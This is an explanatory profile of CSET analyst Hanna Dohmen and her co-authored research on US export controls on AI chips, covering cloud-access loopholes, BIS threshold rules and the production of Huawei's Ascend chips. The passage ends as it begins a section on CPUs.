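# Hanna Dohmen: career and research on semiconductors and export controls

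## Education, career and co-authors

Hanna Dohmen is a Senior Research Analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research organisation in Washington. She studies US export controls on advanced computer chips. Export controls are government rules that require a licence to send certain goods, software or technology abroad. She also works on the supply chain behind those chips and on China's science and technology system. Much of her published work examines how the chip controls affect China and everyone else. In February 2025 she testified before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a body that advises Congress. Reporters also ask her for comment when the rules look likely to change. CSET's list of her 2026 press comments includes one to The Washington Post on a bill to widen controls on chipmaking equipment and one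 to The Wall Street Journal on memory chips and tariffs.

Dohmen has a BS in Regional and Comparative Studies of Europe and Asia from Georgetown. In fall 2018, she was a research intern at the American-German Institute (AGI) in Washington. According to AGI's *Hanna Dohmen* page, she was then a third-year student in Georgetown's School of Foreign Service, focusing on cybersecurity and minoring in Chinese, and had studied in Beijing. She listed her main interests as German-American relations, the European Union, cybersecurity and China's future in international relations.

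She then worked as a consultant, advising multinational companies on geopolitical, regulatory and reputational risks. The USCC's *Hanna Dohmen* biography describes her employer as a geopolitical advisory firm but doesn't give its name or any dates.

The best available date for Dohmen's arrival at CSET is June 2022, based on a staff entry beneath *China's leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks* (2023), CSET's notice of a newspaper article that quoted her. The entry lists her as a Research Analyst working on US competitiveness in AI and machine learning and on US-China technology competition. It doesn't mention chips either. They first appear in her publications in May 2023, in the first of two papers on renting computing power through the cloud, and most of her publications since then are about them. She does not seem to have explained in print why she took up semiconductor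 policy.

Dohmen was still a Research Analyst when she testified in February 2025, but by mid-2026 CSET's *Our Team* page listed her as a Senior Research Analyst. She was still publishing with CSET that autumn, when Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, credited a new report on checking where exported chips end up to her and two other CSET authors.

Alongside her CSET job, Dohmen is a nonresident fellow at the Global China Hub of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. She was due to begin a J.D., the standard American law degree, at Georgetown University Law Center in August 2024. Her Atlantic Council biography lists her law studies as still to come, so the fellowship began before then. On Bluesky, Dohmen (2025) describes herself as a part-time J.D. candidate. Part-time law degrees in the United States usually take about four years, so she would be a little past halfway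 in December 2026.

### CSET and its funders

CSET opened in 2019 inside Georgetown's Walsh School of Foreign Service, with Jason Matheny as founding director. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, now runs it. CSET says it gives decision-makers data-driven analysis of the security implications of emerging technologies. It is a think tank with an unusually large data team, which collects and cleans information on subjects such as grants, research papers and chip suppliers, and publishes some of it through a project called the Emerging Technology Observatory.

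Most of CSET's money has come from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, which gave $55 million in January 2019. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* page lists the grant under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". CSET later announced another $42 million from Open Philanthropy, which brought its total funds for 2019 to 2025 to more than $100 million. It also thanked the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation and the Public Interest Technology University Network. By then CSET had more than 50 full-time staff and had published more than 120 reports.

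A funder worried about advanced AI has paid for much of this research, and limiting computing power is one of the standard proposals for addressing that worry. CSET says in its *Funding Policy* that it is committed to intellectual independence and that its research agenda comes from policymakers' questions and its staff's sense of where more data would help. Its work does not always favour more controls, which is somewhat better evidence of independence than a stated policy. In a January 2024 submission on Dohmen's publication list, CSET researchers advised the Commerce Department against some of the controls it was considering.

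CSET's publications come in several formats, which differ in length and scope. Reports are the long studies, such as the one on the Chinese Academy of Sciences that Dohmen and three colleagues published in October 2024. Data briefs each analyse one body of data. Her *Spurring Science* (November 2023) examined more than 200,000 US government grants for AI research, awarded to companies and universities between January 2017 and May 2023. Data snapshots, such as her 2024 piece on Huawei's AI chip, are shorter still and use a small set of figures to make a single point. Explainers describe a new rule for readers.

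Public comments are addressed to US agencies, which often publish draft regulations and invite outsiders to respond in writing. Dohmen and her colleagues have submitted comments more than once on chip and cloud rules. Testimony goes to Congress or one of its commissions, under the witness's own name. She has mostly used the magazine *Foreign Affairs* for arguments aimed at general readers.

### The co-authors

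Dohmen rarely publishes alone, and her bylines do not show who contributed what. Findings in a joint paper are therefore attributable to all its co-authors.

Jacob Feldgoise, a Senior Data Research Analyst at CSET, is by far her most frequent co-author. He specialises in analysing data on chip specifications, chipmakers and the companies that make chipmaking equipment. He and Dohmen wrote the explainer on the October 2023 revision of the chip rules, the Huawei snapshot, a 2024 public comment on a proposed rule and a 2025 analysis of China's share of the chipmaking equipment market. They also wrote the October 2026 chip-tracking report with Kyle Miller, a Senior Research Analyst on CSET's cybersecurity and AI project.

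Emily Weinstein came to the subject through research on China. She was a Research Fellow at CSET when the first big chip controls appeared, and she worked on China's technology system and on how allies might organise export controls. She and Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce Department official, proposed a new export control regime among "techno-democracies", according to CSET's *Hardware and Compute* page. She wrote the two cloud access papers of 2023 and the Chinese Academy of Sciences report with Dohmen. She is no longer on CSET's staff list.

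Tim Fist, the fourth author of the cloud papers, worked at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, which published the papers jointly with CSET. Dohmen wrote the Chinese Academy of Sciences report with Cole McFaul and Sam Bresnick. McFaul and Bresnick also wrote an op-ed for *Foreign Policy* on how China turns civilian technology to military use. Bresnick, a Research Fellow, has since argued that relaxing US restrictions on advanced AI chips would undermine America's long-term technological advantage.

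Dohmen had two more co-authors on her *Foreign Affairs* articles. Charles Kupchan, a Georgetown professor of international affairs who worked on European policy in the Obama White House, co-wrote "The Limits of the China Chip Ban" with Dohmen and Feldgoise in July 2024. Owen Daniels, CSET's Associate Director of Analysis, co-wrote "China's Overlooked AI Strategy" with Dohmen a year later. That article is about open models, which are AI models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

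### The export control rules

Nearly everything these people wrote together assumes some knowledge of how US export controls work.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which control exports of commercial goods that also have military uses. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, its destination, its recipient and its intended use. For example, a chip that can be exported to Germany without a licence may need one for China, or only for a particular Chinese company. BIS can refuse a licence or grant it, with or without conditions. In some cases it announces beforehand that it will presume refusal.

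Feldgoise told Tavenner that BIS looks for diverted goods using trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips from industry, companies' own disclosures and checks on overseas buyers. Enforcement is harder for AI chips because a chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user.

The Entity List identifies specific organisations. Exports to them need a licence, which BIS often refuses. The best-known entry is Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and electronics company, which BIS added in 2019. Listing stops an American firm from shipping to Huawei, but on its own it does much less to stop a factory in Taiwan from making chips to Huawei's design.

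The foreign direct product rule closes that gap by extending US controls to goods made abroad with certain US technology, software or equipment, even if the finished product contains nothing American. For example, if a Chinese company designs a chip and a Taiwanese plant etches it with American machines, the rule can make the sale subject to a US licence. The rule's reach is very wide because almost every advanced chip plant uses some American machines. In 2020 BIS used a version of it to cut Huawei off from its main supplier of advanced chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

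#### October 2022

On 7 October 2022, BIS combined these tools in a set of rules aimed at China's whole chip industry. Earlier chip controls had mostly targeted particular companies or military uses. The new rules required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any buyer in China.

A chip fell under the rules if it met two tests at once. The first concerned computing speed: multiply the trillions of operations the chip performs each second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on, and the result had to be 4,800 or more. The second concerned how fast the chip could exchange data with other chips, with a threshold of 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI models, performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. That gives

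$$312 \times 16 = 4{,}992,$$

and its links to other chips carry 600 gigabytes per second, so it met both tests.

The package also targeted China's ability to make such chips. It restricted chipmaking equipment and required licences to supply Chinese plants making logic chips (the kind that do calculations) at the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or better, with separate thresholds for memory chips. It also restricted goods bound for Chinese supercomputers. New foreign direct product rules extended the chip and supercomputer controls to goods made outside the United States. US persons controls barred American citizens, residents and companies from supporting advanced chip production in China without a licence. An American engineer could therefore break the rules by servicing a machine in a Chinese plant, even if no controlled item changed hands.

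The government's official reasons were about security. BIS said that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to build military systems, including weapons of mass destruction, to speed up military planning and decisions, and to commit human rights abuses. Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had described a broader aim. He said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough, and that the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced chips. Keeping chips out of weapons programmes means restricting who gets them, whereas keeping a large lead means slowing an entire economy's progress in computing, so the same controls could succeed at one goal and fail at the other. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes leaders in both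 countries as treating chips and AI as critical to economic competitiveness as well as to national security, which suggests the two goals were bound to overlap.

Nelson (2022) interviewed Weinstein for *U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls on the PRC* two months after the rules came out. Weinstein expected them to delay Chinese AI and add costs rather than halt it. She saw a major risk of shutdown for only one company, the memory-chip maker Yangtze Memory Technologies. Nvidia had already announced the A800, a chip that fell just short of the threshold. It kept the A100's computing speed but cut the data links to 400 gigabytes per second, so it did not meet the rules' second test. Weinstein did not think such workarounds were necessarily bad, since she wanted American firms to keep earning money where security allowed it.

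She worried more about allies. She told Nelson that no country likes another governing its exports, and that controls Washington imposes alone can work at first but then become less effective, or even counterproductive. South Korea concerned her most. Samsung and SK Hynix ran chip plants in China, and the United States had given them only one-year exemptions. She wanted Washington to use the foreign direct product rule as little as possible and to bring in allied governments before acting.

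BIS revised the rules in October 2023, partly to cover chips like the A800, and again in December 2024. A BIS rule of January 2026 loosened them by implementing President Trump's decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X chips to China in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra. The 2022 rules covered the shipment of chips but left Chinese companies largely free to rent the same chips in data centres abroad, a gap that Dohmen, Feldgoise, Weinstein and Fist wrote about in 2023. BIS tightened the rules on 16 November 2026 by issuing controls on some of that remote access, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

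## 2023 to early 2024: the chip rules and access through the cloud

### Why rented chips escaped the rules

On 16 May 2023, Dohmen, Feldgoise, Weinstein and Fist published the first of two posts on whether the United States could stop Chinese companies from renting chips it barred them from buying. CNAS's *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud* (2023) summarises their conclusion that a China-wide restriction did not look feasible and might do harm. A news report had recently alleged that a Chinese organisation of concern was using controlled chips through a cloud provider. The report did not establish that the provider was outside China, but the four authors thought renting abroad could become common if the chips available there became far better than those in China.

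The rules did not cover renting chips through the cloud because of how BIS defines an export. A cloud customer runs programs on a chip that stays where it is. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS decided in January 2009 that supplying computing capacity this way is a service outside the EAR, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014. BIS also treats the customer, rather than the cloud provider, as the exporter. BIS therefore could not use its usual grounds for requiring a licence (the item, the recipient and the use) to regulate the provider.

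That left US persons controls, which the CSET version of the post described as the only legal tool. These controls can cover a service, but only if the American involved knows that the work supports a restricted activity. They don't cover separately incorporated foreign subsidiaries of American firms, but they cover Americans who work there.

The authors considered two goals. The first was to keep all users in China from accessing the advanced chips covered by the October 2022 controls. The second, which they examined in a follow-up CSET post, was to stop US cloud providers from supplying any computing service, advanced or not, to China's military, security and intelligence bodies.

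One of their examples for the second goal was a data centre in Indonesia owned by a French company such as OVHcloud. The company is not a US person. If no American takes part in the sale, the United States has no control over it, and US allies have no equivalent law of their own. If an American does take part, the answer depends on the customer:

- If the American knows that the customer is a Chinese military intelligence body, or that the work supports weapons of mass destruction, the existing rules already require a licence.
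- If the customer belongs to China's wider military, security or intelligence services, BIS could require a licence. Congress gave it that power in December 2022, but BIS had not yet used it.
- If the customer is an ordinary Chinese company, the second goal doesn't apply. The first goal would, but BIS would have to write a new rule, and the authors said only that it "arguably" had the authority.

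The French company could avoid all of this by keeping Americans off its China sales team. This was a large part of the case against a China-wide restriction. American providers had no such way out, so the restriction would mostly hurt them and send business to foreign competitors. The authors also pointed out that cloud providers had no duty to find out where their customers were or which chips they used. BIS could punish a provider only if it discovered afterwards that the provider had known. A Chinese company could also make up some of the lost computing power by buying or renting more uncontrolled chips.

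They thought targeting particular organisations was more feasible, but it has most of the same problems. China's policy of military-civil fusion, which encourages civilian companies to share technology with the armed forces, also makes it nearly impossible to be sure that any Chinese customer is purely commercial.

### The October 2023 update

BIS revised the chip controls on 17 October 2023. In a CSET explainer, Dohmen and Feldgoise analysed more than 100 chips to see which the new rules covered. The main change was to drop the data-link test, which Nvidia had designed the A800 not to meet. BIS kept the computing-speed test and added two more, one for performance density and one for whether the maker designed or marketed the chip for data centres.

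BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines total processing performance as

$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{MacTOPS} \times \text{bit length}.$$

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add calculations the chip can do each second, in trillions. Chipmakers usually count each of these as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the speed on the datasheet. A chip may run at different speeds for numbers of different lengths, in which case the highest result counts. Performance density is then

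$$\text{PD} = \frac{\text{TPP}}{\text{area of the advanced logic dies in mm}^2}.$$

The area includes all logic dies made with three-dimensional transistors, which usually means the 16-nanometre generation or better. It excludes separate memory stacks.

Dohmen and Feldgoise inferred that officials wanted to lower the TPP threshold from 4,800 to 1,600 because a Chinese company could train a large model on a larger number of weaker chips. The lower threshold alone would also have caught gaming chips and discontinued data-centre chips. Density helps separate newer, more efficient chips from old ones that need much more silicon to reach the same speed.

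| Type of chip | TPP | Performance density | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre | 4,800 or more | Any | Regular licence |
| Data centre | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Regular licence |
| Data centre | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | Lighter tier |
| Data centre | 1,600 to under 4,800 | 3.2 to under 5.92 | Lighter tier |
| Other | 4,800 or more | Any | Lighter tier |

The A100 has a TPP of 4,992, the same as its score on the 2022 speed test, so it needs a regular licence whatever its density. The A800 is just as fast, so it needs one too.

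For weaker chips, the licensing tier depends on density. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 3,000 and 500 square millimetres of advanced logic has a density of 6 and needs a regular licence. If the same chip had 1,000 square millimetres, its density would be 3 and it would fall into the lighter tier. Putting several weak chips on one circuit board doesn't avoid the thresholds, because the calculation covers the whole board.

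For chips in the lighter tier, a seller must notify BIS at least 25 days before shipping to China or another country under a US arms embargo, and BIS then decides whether to allow the export. Shipments to other destinations need no licence. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming chip was in this tier, so a seller could send one to a Baidu subsidiary in Vietnam without asking BIS.

The thresholds for individual chips still appear to apply in late 2026. BIS used the control categories built on them, 3A090 and 4A090, in its November 2026 rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS's treatment of licence applications has changed more. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) eased the review of some exports to China, but sellers still need a licence.

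#### Buyers' headquarters and chip factories

The October 2022 controls on chip exports covered China and Macau, and the update added 43 countries, mostly in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia. It also used the location of a buyer's headquarters to prevent circumvention, which BIS had not done before. Outside the listed countries, a seller now needed a licence for the most advanced chips if it knew that a party to the deal, or that party's ultimate parent, was headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo.

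Dohmen and Feldgoise used Nvidia's H100 to show the effect of the rules. BIS would probably refuse a licence to send one to an Alibaba subsidiary in Saudi Arabia, but would probably approve sending the same chip to OVHcloud there. It would judge a sale to a Tencent subsidiary in Germany case by case.

Another concern was that a Chinese firm could send a foundry (a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs) the design for a controlled chip and describe it as something weaker. Foundries had no technology for checking TPP or density from a design file, so they mostly had to trust the customer. BIS required them to treat it as a warning sign, and investigate further, if the product would contain more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (fast memory stacked beside the processor).

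Dohmen and Feldgoise thought this would make evasion much harder. BIS evidently wanted to go further, because it then issued *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The rule requires foundries to presume that certain advanced logic chips are controlled data-centre chips unless they can show otherwise. In November 2026 BIS reduced the ways to overcome this presumption.

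The headquarters-based control barred Chinese companies from buying chips for their own overseas data centres without a licence, but they could still rent access to chips from American or other foreign providers. Dohmen and Feldgoise expected BIS to take up this gap within a year, but it took three years.

### The January 2024 advice to BIS

BIS had asked for comments on cloud access, and CSET (2024) replied on 17 January, listing Feldgoise and Dohmen as the contacts. It recommended against restricting US companies that rent computing power to Chinese customers, for three reasons.

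The first was that the headquarters-based control had already dealt with the most worrying route. Chinese companies would probably be more comfortable sending data to a Chinese-owned data centre abroad than to a foreign-owned one, and Chinese regulators might be more lenient about it. The second was that few Chinese companies were likely to be renting from US providers while the gap between the chips available inside and outside China remained fairly small. The third was that the drawbacks of a restriction outweighed its limited benefits.

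CSET expected foreign providers to fill the gap left by American ones. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about two-thirds of the cloud market in early 2023, but Yotta, an Indian company, had ordered 16,000 H100s and planned to order 16,000 more. CSET also thought that Chinese developers without access to foreign clouds would turn to Chinese chips, giving their designers more users and a stronger software base. Washington would also lose a source of information about China's progress in AI, which it could follow if it instead required US providers to report how much computing power Chinese customers were renting.

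The estimate that the problem was small relied on thin evidence, since CSET said there was little public data on Chinese use of foreign clouds. CSET said the problem would grow if the performance gap widened, because training abroad would become cheaper and faster. China's Data Security Law, which can require a security review before certain data leaves the country, would counteract this. But CSET thought regulators might still approve transfers that served China's AI ambitions and contained no confidential military or intelligence data.

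BIS had also asked about monitoring the development of large AI models by anyone, Chinese or not. CSET thought a threshold for the amount of computing used was probably the best way to find them, but saw difficulties. BIS would have more models than it could review if it set the threshold too low, and would miss smaller models with dangerous capabilities if it set it too high. Developers also kept reducing the computing needed for training, and might split a job among several providers so that none saw the total.

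Even after finding a large model, officials would have trouble judging its capabilities, which can change during development and sometimes become apparent only after extensive testing. CSET suggested starting with a requirement to notify BIS, which would let officials adjust the threshold before imposing anything stricter.

Any of these options would require providers to know who their customers were. Later in 2024, CSET commented on a Commerce Department proposal that US cloud providers identify their customers.

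#### The case for controlling the cloud

Heim and Egan (2023) had answered the same BIS request a month before CSET did, with *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*. Lennart Heim was at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and Janet Egan was a student at the Harvard Kennedy School. They argued that cloud access is easier to control precisely than chip exports. Once a chip has left the country, the exporting government has little say over who uses it or for what. A cloud provider can check a customer's identity, cut off access at any time, and measure how much computing the customer uses, which it already does for billing.

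They proposed identity checks for customers whose use exceeded a high threshold, initially $10^{26}$ operations for training a model. US providers would refuse that much computing to organisations on the Entity List. To catch customers who split their work among several companies, providers could compare records using cryptographic methods that reveal only the customers they have in common.

Heim and Egan also opposed a blanket ban on Chinese customers, for much the same reasons as CSET. They differed mostly in emphasis. CSET treated a ban on listed organisations as a fallback if BIS insisted on acting, while Heim and Egan recommended one. Their case is strongest for American providers, which answer to American regulators, and weaker for a foreign company that has bought the chips and has no American staff, like the French company in the 2023 example.

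### Cloud access since 2024

The problem grew, as CSET had said it might. By November 2026, Chinese AI companies were hurrying to reserve Nvidia chips in foreign data centres before Washington could restrict them, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). Smaller Chinese labs were considering approaching providers in Southeast Asia. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that overseas data centres could supply about a third of China's AI computing by the end of 2027, according to an Associated Press report in ABC News, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026). That forecast makes it hard to keep describing the problem as minimal, as CSET once did.

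A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the Commerce Department control remote access itself, so BIS would no longer have to find an American involved in the sale. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, and it was still pending in the Senate in mid-November. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, warned that closing the cloud route could push buyers towards smuggled chips.

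#### The dispute over Chinese subsidiaries

CSET's first reason depended on the headquarters-based control working. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips. The rule also moved the headquarters requirement for the most advanced chips to a different section of the regulations, according to *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items*. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and some companies wondered whether the headquarters requirement had lapsed with it.

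BIS issued guidance on 31 May 2026 saying that companies "must continue to obtain an export license" for such sales, as quoted in Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). BIS held that the requirement had applied continuously since November 2023. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) explains that the requirement was older than the AI Diffusion Rule, so the decision not to enforce that rule did not affect it. But Bloomberg reported, according to Tech Times, that Trump administration officials disagreed about whether their policy had left a loophole, and whether companies had used it to send Nvidia's Blackwell chips to Chinese-linked firms in Malaysia and Singapore.

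BIS seems to have the better legal argument, but about a year of doubt must have weakened the rule in practice. CSET had counted on the rule to close the most dangerous route.

#### The November 2026 rule

BIS acted on rented chips in November 2026. Tang (2026) reported in *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology* that Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive days earlier over his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China. Megaspeed denies diverting chips. According to the BIS press release (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

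BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to export advanced chips if the seller knows they are going to a data centre that will provide a large amount of computing to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Large" means a combined TPP of more than 12,000,000, which is

$$12{,}000{,}000 \div 4{,}992 \approx 2{,}400$$

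A100s, or far fewer of Nvidia's newer chips. Linked data centres count together. The requirement also applies if a data centre starts serving Chinese companies at this scale after receiving its chips. Computing for commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products, is exempt.

The rule also added a licence requirement for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempted US-headquartered companies that meet reporting conditions. The French-owned data centre in Indonesia now needs a licence for new advanced chips even if it has no Chinese customers or American sales staff.

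In 2023 the four authors had treated US persons controls as the only way to restrict cloud access under the existing regulations. BIS found another way by attaching the condition to the chips. This also weakens the argument that foreign providers would replace American ones, since foreign providers need American chips too. The condition doesn't fully replace the bill in Congress, because chips in a data centre inside the United States don't need to be exported. Tang and Tran describe the bill as one way to settle who may use those chips remotely.

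The rule had large early effects. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that everyone in China would have less advanced computing to work with and that Tencent's next models would probably be delayed, ABC News reported. Some sellers went further than the rule required. They told specialist AI cloud companies that they would not supply chips if any capacity went to Chinese firms, according to CNBC reporting cited in Stan (2026), *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*.

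It is too early to know whether the other drawbacks CSET predicted, stronger Chinese chipmakers and less information for Washington, will follow. Splitting work among providers may also remain a problem, because a Chinese company could rent less than the threshold from each of several unconnected data centres. Data centres already above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November 2026, to get a licence to keep serving those customers.

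## 2024 to 2025: measuring China's chips, equipment and research

In its January 2024 advice to BIS, CSET warned that Chinese developers without access to foreign clouds would turn to Chinese chips. How much this mattered depended on how good those chips were and how many China could make. Dohmen and Feldgoise addressed both questions in *Pushing the Limits*, a June 2024 data snapshot about Huawei's Ascend chips. These were probably the most widely used of the more than 180 AI chip products CSET was tracking at the time from over 30 Chinese organisations.

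### Huawei's Ascend chips

Huawei released the Ascend 910 in 2019. TSMC made it on a 7-nanometre process until the foreign direct product rule ended that arrangement in 2020. A second generation, the Ascend 910B, appeared in technical documents in October 2022. Feldgoise and Dohmen believed, as press reports had suggested, that China's leading foundry, SMIC, was making it.

They compared the two generations using technical documents for the chips and for more than 20 server products that contained them. The fastest 910 was rated at 320 trillion operations per second (TFLOPS) on 16-bit numbers, about the same as Nvidia's A100. The fastest 910B was rated at 400 TFLOPS.

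Each Ascend chip has a number of AI cores. A core contains a matrix unit, which does most of the work, and one or two vector units, which handle simpler operations. Feldgoise and Dohmen divided the increase of 80 TFLOPS as follows:

- 40 came from a higher clock speed, meaning that the chip goes through more cycles each second.
- 20 came from a second vector unit in each core.
- 20 came from a change in what Huawei counted. Its figure for the 910 included only the matrix units, while its figure for the 910B included the vector units too.

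Counting the vector units in both generations puts the 910 at 340 TFLOPS and reduces the improvement to 60 TFLOPS. The 910B also had fewer active cores than the 910. The breakdown doesn't list that loss separately, so the clock-speed figure is presumably net of it.

The figure of 60 may be slightly unfair to Huawei. Feldgoise and Dohmen say in a note that Huawei probably didn't count the 910's vector units because machine-learning software couldn't use them. If so, part of the accounting change reflected a real gain for users.

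To check Huawei's ratings, they calculated each 910B model's speed with the formula

$$\text{TFLOPS} = \frac{8{,}704 \times \text{active cores} \times \text{clock speed in GHz}}{1{,}000},$$

where 8,704 is the number of operations a core performs in each cycle. The 910B3 has 20 active cores and, by their reckoning, runs at 1.8 GHz:

$$\frac{8{,}704 \times 20 \times 1.8}{1{,}000} \approx 313.$$

Huawei's documents gave the 910B3's clock speed as 1.65 GHz. That would have made it identical to the 910B4 on every input to the formula, yet Huawei rated the 910B3 at 313 TFLOPS and the 910B4 at 280. Feldgoise and Dohmen concluded that 1.65 GHz was an error and substituted the 910B2's speed of 1.8 GHz, which made the formula's result match Huawei's rating. The correction is sensible, but because they chose the clock speed to fit the rating, the match isn't independent evidence for the formula.

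#### Fewer cores

The 910B models had only 20 to 25 active cores, compared with 30 to 32 in the 910 models. Feldgoise and Dohmen offered two explanations, assuming in both that SMIC's factories were the constraint.

One possible explanation was poor yield, meaning that too little of a factory's output works. Huawei might have kept the 32-core layout but been able to switch on only 20 to 25 cores because SMIC's process left too many defective.

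The other was limited capacity, which might have led Huawei to design a smaller die (the piece of silicon that holds the cores) to get more chips from each wafer. The 910's main die measured 456 square millimetres, and a wafer had room for 120 of them. Removing six cores and changing nothing else would shrink the die to 422 square millimetres and make room for 131, or 9% more. The actual reduction in size was less certain because Huawei had also expanded one of the chip's on-board memories from 32 to 192 megabytes, which takes up more space.

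They concluded that export controls had almost certainly slowed Huawei but hadn't stopped it. Huawei had produced a real alternative to Nvidia's A100, and Baidu, Tencent and the voice-recognition company iFLYTEK had bought it. But Huawei needed at least two years to redesign the chip for a Chinese factory, and the new version was only about 1.2 times as fast as its predecessor, while Nvidia tripled the speed of its chips between the A100 and the H100. SMIC's limited capacity also forced Huawei to choose between making AI chips and smartphone chips.

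#### TSMC's dies

In October 2024, TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer suspected of ordering dies on Huawei's behalf. Sophgo denied any link to Huawei. TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart, had examined a 910B die and found that TSMC made it, not SMIC, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*.

Government officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that TSMC had made more than 2 million Ascend 910B dies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. Lennart Heim, by then at the research organisation RAND, put the number at nearly 3 million in *TSMC could face US$1 billion fine over chip*, a Reuters report carried by the South China Morning Post. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, counted more than 2.9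 million and said Huawei could use them in both the 910B and its successor, the 910C. TechInsights later found TSMC dies in several 910C chips as well, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025).

This undermines the study's account of how Huawei made the 910B. SMIC did make some Ascend dies, but if TSMC supplied so many of them from Taiwan, the 910B is much weaker evidence of Chinese manufacturing progress. SMIC's yields also don't easily explain missing cores on dies that TSMC made, unless Huawei set one specification low enough for both manufacturers to meet.

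The smaller-die explanation looks even weaker. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that each of the 910C's two main dies measures about 665 square millimetres. If the 910B used the same die, as Patel and colleagues' account implies, its die was nearly 50% larger than the original 910's. Leaving out cores may still have made room for the extra memory, a possible motive that Feldgoise and Dohmen had suggested.

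They also misread the 910C. They saw that early documents listed 50 cores for its top model and later ones listed 24, and inferred that Huawei had cut it back to match the 910B, possibly because of manufacturing problems. The chip Huawei sold has two dies with 24 matrix cores each, or 48 in total, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by Huawei engineers. The paper calls the chip the Ascend 910, but *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) identifies it as the 910C. The later documents were probably counting the cores on one die.

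#### What held up

The technical analysis has held up better because it did not depend on who made the chip. Zuo and colleagues report 48 vector cores on each die, two for every matrix core. According to *AMLA* (2025), each die also has 192 megabytes of the expanded on-board memory and 64 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the same as the study's figures for the top 910B models.

The formula also passes a rough independent test. For 48 cores at 1.8 GHz, it gives 752 TFLOPS on 16-bit numbers, or about 1,500 on 8-bit numbers if halving the number of bits doubles the speed. Zuo and colleagues report that each chip processed 6,688 tokens (pieces of text) per second, or 4.45 tokens per second for every TFLOPS of computing power, which also implies about 1,500 TFLOPS.

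The broader conclusion that controls slowed Huawei without stopping it still looks right, although Huawei kept going partly by getting around them. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, and they thought output would have been much lower without the TSMC dies. They agreed that SMIC's yields were poor, but by late 2025 they expected the main bottleneck to be high-bandwidth memory, which the 2024 study had not identified as a constraint. Huawei had relied on foreign memory as well as foreign dies, and Samsung alone had sent China 11.4 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory.

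Patel and colleagues expected the memory shortage to keep Huawei below a million chips in 2026. Epoch AI's median estimate for the year is 1.5 million. About half of those would be a version of the new Ascend 950 that probably uses slower, more plentiful memory. That is a large increase, but the 950 has about half the computing speed of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's total computing output at less than 4% of Nvidia's.

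The 950 also somewhat supports the study's reasoning about yields. Huawei reduced each main die from about 665 to about 400 square millimetres, and Epoch AI thinks Huawei did this because the chip depends much more on SMIC. A larger die is more likely to contain a defect, so smaller dies waste less of a wafer.

### CPUs caught by the AI chip rules

In August 2024 Dohmen and Feldgoise applied the method behind their Ascend formula to central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers and servers. Their co-author was Brian Love, a software engineer, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Should Clarify Whether Chip Controls Apply to AI-Capable CPUs, Researchers Say*.

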